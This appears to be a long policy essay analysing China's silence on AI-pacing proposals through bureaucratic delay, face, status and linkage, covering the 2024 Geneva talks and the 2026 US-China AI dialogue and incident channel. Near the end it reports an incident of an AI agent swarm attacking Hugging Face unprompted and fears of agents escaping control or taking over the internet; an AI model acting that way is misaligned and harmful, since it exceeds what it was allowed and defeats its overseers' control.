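Approval can take a long time even when every agency is willing. Suppose, for illustration, that seven bodies must approve a text and each has a 90% chance of doing so within a month. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven approve it in that month is 0.9^7, or 48%. If each has a 70% chance, it is 8%. A deadline from the top leadership changes this, because the agencies then all try to finish by the same date.

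Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied investment projects in the 1980s, when agencies were bargaining over money, so their account may fit a diplomatic decision less well. But *New Foreign Policy Actors in China* (2010), by Linda Jakobson and Dean Knox, found something similar in foreign policy shortly before Xi took power, when the foreign ministry was only one of many bodies competing for influence. In 2024 a State Department spokesperson also described nuclear issues as "often highly compartmentalized within (Chinese) government circles", according to Reuters' *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024).

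Xi has tried to fix this by moving decisions upwards. In 2018 he turned the Party's informal coordinating groups on foreign affairs and cyberspace into permanent commissions, both of which he chairs, and in 2023 the Party added one for science and technology. These bodies can overrule a ministry that is holding things up. However, they also send more questions to the same few people, and officials who fear Xi's displeasure have little reason to improvise while they wait. Centralisation has probably sped up decisions only on the subjects Xi cares about. AI as a whole is clearly one of them, since the Politburo devoted a study session to it in April 2025, but a foreign proposal to slow AI down may not be.

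### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also listed officials from the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, but nobody from the armed forces or state security.

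China sent representatives from most of the civilian agencies that would have to approve an agreement, which suggests it did not consider the meeting pointless. But a large delegation can also ensure that nobody says anything new. Yang was a department head and could not have bound the other agencies. When the Americans raised human control of nuclear weapons, which China did not accept at the meeting, nobody on the published list of delegates could speak for China's nuclear forces.

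Afterwards both governments called the talks constructive. The White House said the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In its account, China favoured the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. In August, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, China said the two sides would hold a second round at an appropriate time. They had not held one when Biden left office in January 2025.

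It is unclear why no date was set for a second round of the Geneva talks. Chinese agencies may not have agreed on what to say next. Beijing may have preferred to wait for the American election, since a new president could discard whatever the old one had negotiated. It may also have been annoyed, as it was that summer when it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in November without a second round, so the timing of the presidents' meetings seems to have mattered more than the Geneva format.

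### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies to test advanced models and study their risks. Foreigners looking for a Chinese counterpart found several candidates but no official choice. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology belonged to the industry ministry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the new Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance had the backing of their city governments. Tsinghua University had prominent researchers with ties to policymakers. The role promised prestige and foreign contacts, and no candidate had a patron with the authority to make the others withdraw.

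In February 2025, Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event alongside the Paris summit. The association is a network of several institutions that might have competed to become China's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, described it as the work of influential experts with government support. At first it mainly represented China in discussions abroad, whereas the British institute tests models itself.

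Lieberthal and Oksenberg would have expected this kind of compromise, since including every claimant is easier than choosing one. Of the three cases, this one also best fits slow decision-making, because the counterpart eventually appeared without any obvious American concession in exchange.

Still, a wait of about 15 months was not slow by international standards. Canada and South Korea launched their institutes only in November 2024, and France and India announced theirs at the end of January 2025. The loose network that resulted is also not proof that rivalry caused the wait, since such a network has diplomatic advantages. It gives foreign institutes someone to talk to without exposing Chinese developers to official testing.

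### The government dialogue of 2026

Xi raised AI with Trump in South Korea in October 2025 as one of several areas where the two countries could work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) said it was unclear how the White House had responded to his proposal for working-level discussions.

They took it up again in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent had already announced the dialogue, describing a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

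Then little happened in public for four months. In July, after Trump said the leaders would discuss AI, another spokesperson, Lin Jian, said China was willing to implement their "important consensus" on it (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). He did not say what that would involve. On 19 September, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had still signed nothing.

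The next day Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade talks with the United States, in New York. China Daily ran a Xinhua report under the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but the report was almost entirely about trade and mentioned AI only in its last sentence. Four days later China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and said it had taken place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

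At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had also established a dialogue on AI, and "the next exchange will occur by November 2026". The word "next" implies that Washington, like the Chinese commerce ministry, counted the New York session as the first round.

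Moving the AI talks to the trade negotiators changed who could speak for China. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and outranks the ministers of industry, science and commerce, so he could settle disputes that Yang Tao could not. But he has no authority over the armed forces. The negotiators also had to meet because a tariff truce was about to expire, whether or not AI alone would have justified the trip. The risk is that the AI talks will stall whenever the trade talks do.

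Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials were working on the details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very tight and that the two sides would take up specific issues in November. The post suggested that they start by defining what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it fails to report. It also proposed placing the talks in a wider framework with more countries, a familiar Chinese request.

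These are sensible questions, and the suggestion that failing to report should have consequences goes further than the official statements. But the post was commentary, and it did not attribute the list to the negotiator. The remark about time is also rather convenient. The presidents had agreed to the dialogue in May, so if the negotiators were short of time in September, someone had delayed over the summer.

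An incident channel also needs more than an agreement between presidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. China may have a head start on the first step because it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, though those rules would not always cover an AI agent that escapes its developer's control.

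Who answers a hotline also matters, because a faster line will not speed up the reply if the person at the Chinese end must consult several agencies before speaking. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would count as an incident and "who sits at each end". In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, the American ambassador could not reach a senior Chinese official by telephone for hours, even though the two presidents already had a hotline.

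The plans for November confused even close observers. The Korea Times took the promised exchange to be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said instead that both sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November under the trade mechanism, and that their teams were discussing the agenda and participants. Of these accounts, only UDN's gives that date, and it was published before the session was due.

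By early December the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, held at least one round of talks between senior officials, and discussed AI again at presidential level. It was unclear whether the 27 November session had taken place or whether the channel worked. This is slow progress on procedure, and it does not show whether either country will limit anything.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

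After the meeting of 19 November, Trump and Bessent announced "joint guardrails" and an understanding on military AI. The Chinese account carried by Global Times (2026) includes neither, only Xi's general call to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

The American claims are less definite than the headlines suggest. KJZZ quoted Trump as saying "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", which describes a plan to agree on something later. In one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover little more than the decision to start a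 war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Xi's sentence was hardly new. Roytburg reported that in Washington in September he had spoken of the need to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control", and that speakers at the UN Security Council had used much the same language the day before. An official drafting the Chinese summary in November could therefore have written that line without seeking new approval.

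In their accounts of the September summit, the Chinese foreign ministry and the White House described the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly the same words, as The Straits Times noted, presumably because officials had negotiated a text. They differed over the term "super intelligence", a point that rested on Trump's conversation with Xi. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry did not confirm this, according to Mint.

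The November claims look more like the dispute over terminology than the agreement on a channel. Most likely, Xi repeated a general principle and the Americans put it in more specific terms. Alternatively, he may have agreed in conversation to something that the armed forces and other agencies had not yet approved, and the drafters may have left it out for that reason. An insincere leader could also have produced the same gap by agreeing in private and leaving no record. A joint text or a Chinese defence ministry statement repeating Bessent's wording would help settle the matter.

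### What slowness predicts

If slow decisions explain China's silence, its position should move mostly around leaders' meetings, because a summit forces agencies to finish their work and gives them access to the people who can overrule them. That happened in 2026. The two countries agreed to a dialogue at the May summit, the first talks took place four days before the September summit, and the incident channel came out of that summit. In between, China offered Lin Jian's phrase about implementing the consensus.

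However, the clustering of announcements around summits also fits most of the other explanations. Leaders who want good publicity announce things at summits whether or not they are sincere, and American agencies work to the same dates. The clustering makes it more likely that the presidents' limited attention held up progress, but it is weak evidence of what they wanted.

If decision-making is slow, we would also expect junior officials to repeat approved phrases while they wait, since a spokesperson who says something new without clearance takes a personal risk for no reward. But a government that has decided to refuse, and would rather not say so openly, will also tell its spokespeople to repeat approved phrases, so the repetition alone doesn't distinguish delay from refusal. A change in the phrase without a summit would be more informative, for instance if a ministry began to ask technical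 questions about the proposal.

The third prediction is the most useful. A delayed answer should eventually arrive without a new concession, whereas one that Beijing was withholding as a bargaining chip should arrive once it gets a concession in return. The safety association fits the delay explanation fairly well. The incident channel is harder to judge because it emerged from a summit that also extended the trade truce and advanced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China may have accepted the channel on its merits or as part of a package.

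Slow decision-making also becomes a less likely explanation as the silence continues. If a slow government that means to say yes has an even chance of doing so at each leaders' meeting, it will still be silent after one meeting half the time, but after four meetings only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). These numbers are invented, but silence becomes less likely with each opportunity to answer, so an analyst should count those opportunities as well as the months. By early December 2026 the presidents had met twice since Anthropic's call for pacing, and they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida later that month. Two meetings are too few to rule out delay, especially as the American government had not put the proposal to Beijing. Even a long silence would show only that China was not simply slow, without showing which of the other explanations was right.

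### Fast answers and deliberate delays

One objection is that China can answer quickly when it wants to. In September, Guo warned about fear-mongering on the first working day after the weekend in which Amodei and others called for a slowdown, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). On 16 November, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming Shenzhen summit, and she gave her reply about closed blocs on the spot, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A day after that month's new American chip rule, Guo accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

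These replies do little to weaken the explanation, because even a slow bureaucracy can repeat an old complaint quickly. All of them used language that officials had approved long before, and none committed China to anything.

Two other examples of quick decisions are harder to dismiss. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, Beijing announced a matching tariff and export controls on several rare earths. Chinese officials had already been through one trade war and had probably prepared these measures, but they still responded almost at once. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI in April, and by July it had agreed on and issued binding rules with six other agencies, including the industry and science ministries and the police.

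Domestic rules need less agreement than a promise to Washington because they involve no negotiation with a rival, the armed forces can stay out of them, and Beijing can rewrite them at will. The 2023 rules also made concessions to industry between the draft and the final version, so their speed did not mean that the agencies had agreed from the start. Still, anyone who blames years of silence on the number of agencies involved has to explain how seven of them issued the rules so quickly. Most likely, a senior leader wanted the rules. If so, a long silence is mostly due to no senior leader wanting China to respond, and the number of agencies matters less.

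A second objection is that delay can be a choice. A leader who wants to avoid both the commitment and the blame for refusing it can leave the question with a committee. Xi can end a dispute between ministries, so when he lets one run for years, the delay is in some sense his decision. This holds only for disputes that reach him. He may never have seen a proposal from a foreign company, and a subordinate who suspects he would dislike it has good reason not to send it up.

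Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a government is slow or stalling by looking for signs of work. A government that is trying to reach a decision appoints staff, asks for clarification, circulates drafts and sends people who understand the subject. One that is stalling tends to postpone meetings, change the person in charge and reopen points that seemed settled. The 2026 dialogue showed more signs of work than of stalling, at least in September. There were far fewer signs of work on pacing, but the US government officially opposed a slowdown, so Chinese officials had little reason to start.

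### Washington's part in the delay

Divisions within the US government probably caused some of the delay in 2026. On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Two days later he told reporters that Washington would not be "putting on brakes" and, when asked about working with China, said "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Meanwhile, his Treasury Secretary was proposing a formal channel to the Chinese government. A Chinese official advising Xi on whether the Americans were serious could reasonably have waited to see which of them would prevail.

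Members of the administration also disagreed about chips. KJZZ described the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as in favour of selling them to China and Bessent as more hawkish, with Trump acknowledging both views. China promptly published a summary of the Shenzhen meeting, but Washington had yet to publish its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. The two accounts are hard to compare largely because China's is a formal text and the American one consists of remarks to reporters.

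In the earliest and clearest case, Xi proposed working-level discussions on AI in October 2025, and Washington did not visibly answer for seven months, until the two governments announced a dialogue in May 2026. Few Americans took this delay as proof that their government was insincere about AI risk. A new approach to China needed the attention of a busy president and the agreement of several departments. On the charitable reading, Beijing's non-response has the same kind of explanation.

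## Face, status and protest

A government may have a view on a proposal and still withhold its answer because of who asked, how they asked or what else they are doing. China gave reasons of this kind when it turned down three American requests for military or arms control talks between February 2023 and July 2024. None of the requests concerned AI limits, but these refusals are easier to interpret than silence because analysts can compare what China said with what happened next.

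Commentators often put such refusals down to "face". They use the word for several motives, which would call for different American responses.

### What face means

The anthropologist Hu Hsien Chin distinguished two Chinese words for face in *The Chinese Concepts of "Face"* (1944). *Mianzi* is prestige gained through success and display. *Lian* is the community's confidence in someone's moral character, and losing it is much worse than losing mianzi. In diplomacy, a request to sign a rival's document would mostly threaten mianzi, while an accusation of insincerity would threaten lian.

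The sociologist Erving Goffman drew on Hu's article in *On Face-Work* (1955), but he used the idea to explain everyday behaviour in his own society. For Goffman, face is the favourable image a person claims in an encounter, and it depends on others accepting it. He thought the surest way to protect it was to avoid encounters that might threaten it. People who can't avoid them use go-betweens, change the subject or pretend not to have noticed. A ministry that responds to a call for an AI slowdown with a phrase about AI for good may be doing something similar.

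The political scientist Peter Hays Gries applied the idea to Chinese foreign policy in *China's New Nationalism* (2004). He argued that Chinese leaders care about face partly out of real feeling and partly because humiliation abroad weakens their authority at home. One of his cases is the aircraft collision near Hainan in April 2001. China held the 24 American crew members and demanded an apology, which Washington refused to give. Eventually the American ambassador signed a letter saying that his country was "very sorry" for the death of the Chinese pilot and for landing without clearance, and China released the crew. Chinese media translated the letter with a phrase that suggests an apology, while American officials insisted that they had not apologised.

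Other motives can look much like face from the outside. Suppose a Chinese minister declines a call from his American counterpart. If the problem is face, he does not want to be seen answering a summons, and he might take the call if the Americans kept it quiet. If the problem is status, he wants them to treat China as an equal, so he would want a caller of the same rank and a shared agenda, and he would welcome publicity. If the problem is linkage, he is withholding the conversation because of a separate dispute, such as one over an arms sale, so a more polite request would not help. If the problem is domestic audience pressure, he is willing to talk but fears how people at home would react.

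Domestic pressure is hard to measure in China because the government censors the news and decides which protests go ahead. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss showed that Beijing allowed anti-American demonstrations in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. When Chinese officials say that public anger limits their options, they may therefore be describing a constraint that the government helped create. Proposals to slow down AI have not set off street protests in China, so domestic pressure probably matters less on this issue than on Taiwan.

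### The objection that face is a stereotype

Foreigners have long used face to explain Chinese behaviour. The American missionary Arthur Smith opened *Chinese Characteristics*, a popular book of the 1890s, with a chapter on face, which he treated as a key to the national character. But the theory can explain a refusal as saving face, an acceptance as gaining face and silence as avoiding a loss of face, so nothing China does could count against it.

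American leaders also try not to look as if they are giving in. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, but insisted that Moscow keep that part of the bargain secret. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling defined a country's face as what other countries expect it to do, and argued that a government that visibly gives way to one demand invites more.

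Face is a real motive but not unique to China, and analysts should be as ready to see it in Washington as in Beijing. It is useful as an explanation only when it predicts something that other explanations do not, for example, that China will refuse a proposal in public but accept it in private.

### The balloon call, February 2023

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had spent several days over the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry did not explain why until nearly a week later, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023). By then the Pentagon had made the refusal public. A ministry spokesperson, Tan Kefei, said the American action had "failed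 to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, The Hindu reported.

Face fits Wei's refusal of the call better than linkage does. The call would have been about the balloon itself, so refusing it was not linkage in the strict sense. Wei would have had to account for the balloon to the US defense secretary, whose forces had just shot it down, while reporters in both countries waited to hear how the call had gone.

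Other explanations are more mundane. China's defence minister does not command its forces and probably had no approved position to put forward within hours. Experts cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) thought the two countries view crisis management differently. Some Chinese strategists dislike crisis calls on principle because they think a safety net encourages American forces to operate close to China.

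Washington also broke off contact over the balloon. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, called off a visit to Beijing, and on 9 February the House of Representatives condemned China by 419 votes to none. Blinken was protesting, and going would have hurt him politically at home. Few Americans would attribute his decision to his culture.

Diplomatic contact resumed within two weeks. Blinken met Wang Yi on the sidelines of a security conference in Munich on 18 February, although neither government had apologised. Chinese state media described the meeting as an informal contact at the Americans' request, wording one would expect from a government that did not want to seem eager. Wei and Austin did not speak again before Wei left office in March.

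### The defence ministers, June 2023

Wei's successor, General Li Shangfu, had been under American sanctions since 2018. The United States imposed them on Li and on the military's equipment department because China had bought fighter jets and parts of an air defence system from Russia's state arms exporter. When Austin asked to meet Li at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, China declined.

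The foreign ministry's Mao Ning said Washington should "immediately correct the wrongdoing" and create the right atmosphere, but gave no details, according to The Diplomat's *Beijing says Chinese, US defense chiefs won't meet at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2023). She had also questioned the sincerity of a government that asked to talk while sanctioning Chinese officials, according to Axios' *U.S.-China tensions dominated Singapore security dialogue* (2023). Lieutenant General He Lei, a member of Li's delegation, was more specific, telling the South China Morning Post for *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue* that the Chinese military had "formally rejected" the request on 29 May and that a key reason was Washington's refusal to lift the sanctions.

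The sanctions did not prevent Li from meeting Austin, so they were an obstacle only because Beijing treated them as one. Beijing may have refused the meeting to get them lifted, which would be linkage. Eight days before the rejection, President Biden said lifting them was under negotiation, and the State Department then denied any such plan. These conflicting statements may have led Beijing to think the US position was negotiable.

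Status is at least as plausible a motive, because a minister who meets a government that has blacklisted him seems to accept an inferior position. The general's other remarks also suggest this motive. He said that China would talk once it felt the timing was good, and that its military, "not the Americans", should take the initiative. Lifting the sanctions would not have met that condition.

Although China had rejected military talks, Li and Austin shook hands at the opening dinner, where they sat three seats apart at the same table. The next day Austin told the conference that he was "deeply concerned" by China's unwillingness to engage, according to DW's *US defense chief slams China over rejected military talks*. If China had rejected the talks because of concerns about face, public criticism was unlikely to help.

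Less conspicuous contacts went better. CIA director William Burns made an unannounced trip to China in May, according to Axios. In July, Li received Henry Kissinger, a former Secretary of State who was by then a private citizen. Both visits fit the idea that Beijing preferred settings where it did not seem to be yielding. But they also fit linkage, because Burns did not need to see Li and Kissinger had no power to lift the sanctions.

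The United States never lifted its sanctions on Li while he was minister. China dismissed him in October 2023, and the following month Biden and Xi agreed in California to restore military contacts. Austin spoke to the next minister, Dong Jun, by video in April 2024. By then Li had gone and relations had improved, so the timing does not show which explanation is right. Judging by the general's remarks, status is a slightly better explanation than a bargain over sanctions, though Beijing may well have had both in mind.

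### Arms control talks, July 2024

American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, announced that China was putting off a second round. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", and said Washington would have to respect China's core interests if it wanted the talks to continue (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). Five days earlier, China had announced countermeasures against six American military companies and five executives over the same sales (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, 2024).

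*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan, worth just over $1 billion in total, that Washington had approved since the first round of talks. They included $300 million in aircraft parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, both approved in June 2024. In April, Congress had also set aside $2 billion to finance arms for Taiwan.

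This refusal is the clearest case of linkage. China named the other dispute, had just retaliated over it, and said what would have to change. Concern about losing face is a poor explanation, because the talks were between officials of both governments and China had already taken part in one round without apparent embarrassment.

Even so, the arms sales may not fully explain the suspension. Lin announced it in response to a question about American complaints that China had declined a new round and had not replied substantively to American suggestions. China had therefore stopped responding before the announcement, and perhaps before the June sales. The Biden administration had offered Taiwan $80 million in military financing in August 2023, as Liang noted, and China still came to the talks that November. Beijing may have wanted to avoid discussing its growing nuclear arsenal, in which case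 the arms sales gave it a reason it could easily defend at home.

The consultations did not resume before Biden left office in January 2025, but China did not break off all contact. Senior defence officials from both countries met in Beijing in September 2024. In October Washington approved about $2 billion more in arms for Taiwan, and three weeks later Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons at his meeting with Biden in Lima. Days later, Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos, and his ministry blamed the Taiwan sales. Beijing seems to choose which contacts to give up over a dispute, since it kept the presidents' meeting but refused a defence ministers' meeting that it could easily do without.

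All three official explanations referred to the "atmosphere" that the Americans had spoiled or failed to create. This is a set phrase, so the wording alone is weak evidence of motive. China also explained each refusal only after Americans had complained about it publicly, and the explanations were partly an answer to that criticism.

### What to call AI

The US and China use different names for their new AI talks. On 22 September 2026 Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. The White House fact sheet on Xi's visit accordingly named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Straits Times noted that the Chinese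 foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue".

The ministry said that it respected the American wording and that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed, which implied that they had not yet reached one (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Two days later Guo Jiakun still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

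Beijing thus avoided both adopting Trump's term and contradicting his claim that Xi liked it. As with the letter of 2001, each government could describe the outcome to its own public in its own words. The episode shows that China took some care over wording but would go ahead without an agreed name. A government that was very sensitive about authorship might have held up the announcement until Washington withdrew its claim. American insistence on a joint text with "super intelligence" in the title would have been a harder test.

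Agreement on a phrase can also mean less than it seems to. After the May summit, both governments spoke of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their published accounts and found that they did not mean the same thing by the phrase.

Some apparent arguments about form are about who makes the rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue on superintelligence must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Guo wanted the United Nations to have the central role, and no choice of title would settle that disagreement.

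### Two airport welcomes

On 23 September Trump met Xi's plane at Joint Base Andrews. Apart from popes, the last foreign leader a president had greeted there was the British prime minister Harold Macmillan in 1962, according to Gulf News' *Chinese leader arrives in Washington for three-day state visit*. The vice-president had met Xi on his previous state visit, in 2015. Goddard (2026), in *Xi Gets Rare Tarmac Welcome by Trump*, quoted Bloomberg's view that the gesture helped Beijing "to present China as an equal peer".

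Xi was waiting on the red carpet when Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he had not personally welcomed any other leader at an airport since taking office in 2013. The Standard's *Xi gives Trump high-level welcome in Shenzhen with fighter jet flyover*, citing Xinhua, reports that Xi mentioned the greeting at Andrews and spoke of China's tradition of reciprocity and courtesy.

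China can evidently reciprocate within two months when an American gesture flatters it and is easy to return. It is much harder to show that the ceremony made Beijing more willing to discuss AI. The two governments held their first AI session three days before Xi landed at Andrews. Chinese planners may have known about the greeting by then, but the expiring tariff truce gave them a stronger reason to talk. Xi offered an honour of his own in November, but China's account of that meeting was less specific about AI than its account of the September meeting.

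Concern for form may have influenced American policy more visibly. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, but he put off tougher limits, according to American media reports cited by CNA. Asked about his administration's divisions over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticised the "lavish welcome" for Xi in September, according to WSVN's *China's Xi arrives in Washington, kicking off his state visit*. Because it drew criticism from Trump's own party, the greeting was a slightly stronger signal of respect than it looked.

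President Hu Jintao's visit to the White House in April 2006 is a better test because the ceremony went wrong. An announcer introduced the Chinese anthem as that of the Republic of China, the official name of Taiwan's government, and a protester then heckled Hu during his speech. Five months later the two governments launched a new economic dialogue. This is only one case, but it suggests that Beijing can overlook an embarrassment when it wants the talks.

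### What face and linkage predict

If concern for face explains why China does not match American limits on AI, China should be more likely to accept the same limit when Americans propose it privately, when both governments announce it together, or when China can present it as its own idea. The limit's content should matter less than who wrote it and where they presented it. Concern for face differs from reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it, since a government worried about face may privately think the proposal is good.

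By this standard, Anthropic presented its call for pacing very badly. A foreign company made the proposal in public, and its chief executive also wanted Washington to keep its export controls on China. The face explanation predicts that Beijing would not take up the proposal, but so do most of the other explanations.

Earlier cases count against a strong version of the theory, and suggest that face may affect how China agrees to something more than whether it agrees. China co-sponsored the US-led UN resolution of March 2024. Joining 122 other co-sponsors may have made that easier, because nobody could say that Beijing had given in to Washington. The cyber agreement of 2015 is harder to reconcile with the theory, because Beijing negotiated it under what amounted to a public threat of sanctions. But the agreement bound both governments in the same words, so Xi could present it as mutual.

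If linkage is the explanation, contact should stop soon after another dispute flares up, often on several unrelated subjects at once, and resume when that dispute eases, however tactful the Americans have been. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact on a single day, including climate talks and calls between military commanders. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. The two countries had not settled anything about Taiwan, so the dispute had eased only in the sense that time had passed and the presidents had met.

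One weakness of linkage as an explanation is that something has usually improved before contact returns, and an analyst can always call that improvement the cause. To test linkage, analysts would have to specify in advance which dispute matters and what would count as easing it.

Chip controls are the most obvious grievance that might lead China to protest by not responding on AI, but China kept talking to the American military in November 2026 despite a new chip rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. That same week the two militaries discussed safety at sea in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They had also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication.

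The AI dialogue may have been more exposed to the dispute. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks. But she also said China did not know whom to talk to in a divided administration. If the session planned for 27 November did not take place, either problem could have been the reason.

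Washington could fairly easily test whether face explains China's silence. It could propose a modest limit to Beijing in private, through officials of equal rank, while leaving its chip controls as they are. If China accepted in private what it had ignored in public, that would be good evidence that the presentation had been the obstacle. If China still did not answer, face would be a less likely explanation, and linkage, distrust or disagreement would be more likely.

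## Doubts about American motives

A government may reject a proposed limit on AI because it suspects the proposer of trying to keep its country behind. Chinese state media raised this objection in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for both slower AI development and a continued American lead over China. The suspicion could be sincere or a convenient excuse, and it could be mistaken even if sincere.

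### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, and its progress could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would allow researchers to make it much safer.

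His plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

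The plan initially required nothing of China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, its third step had four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. One of the higher levels would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei considered a full pause unlikely.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to act against chip smuggling and remote use of data centres outside China, and to penalise distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He wrote that a key part of pacing was "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that democracies had room to slow down (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier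 model development*).

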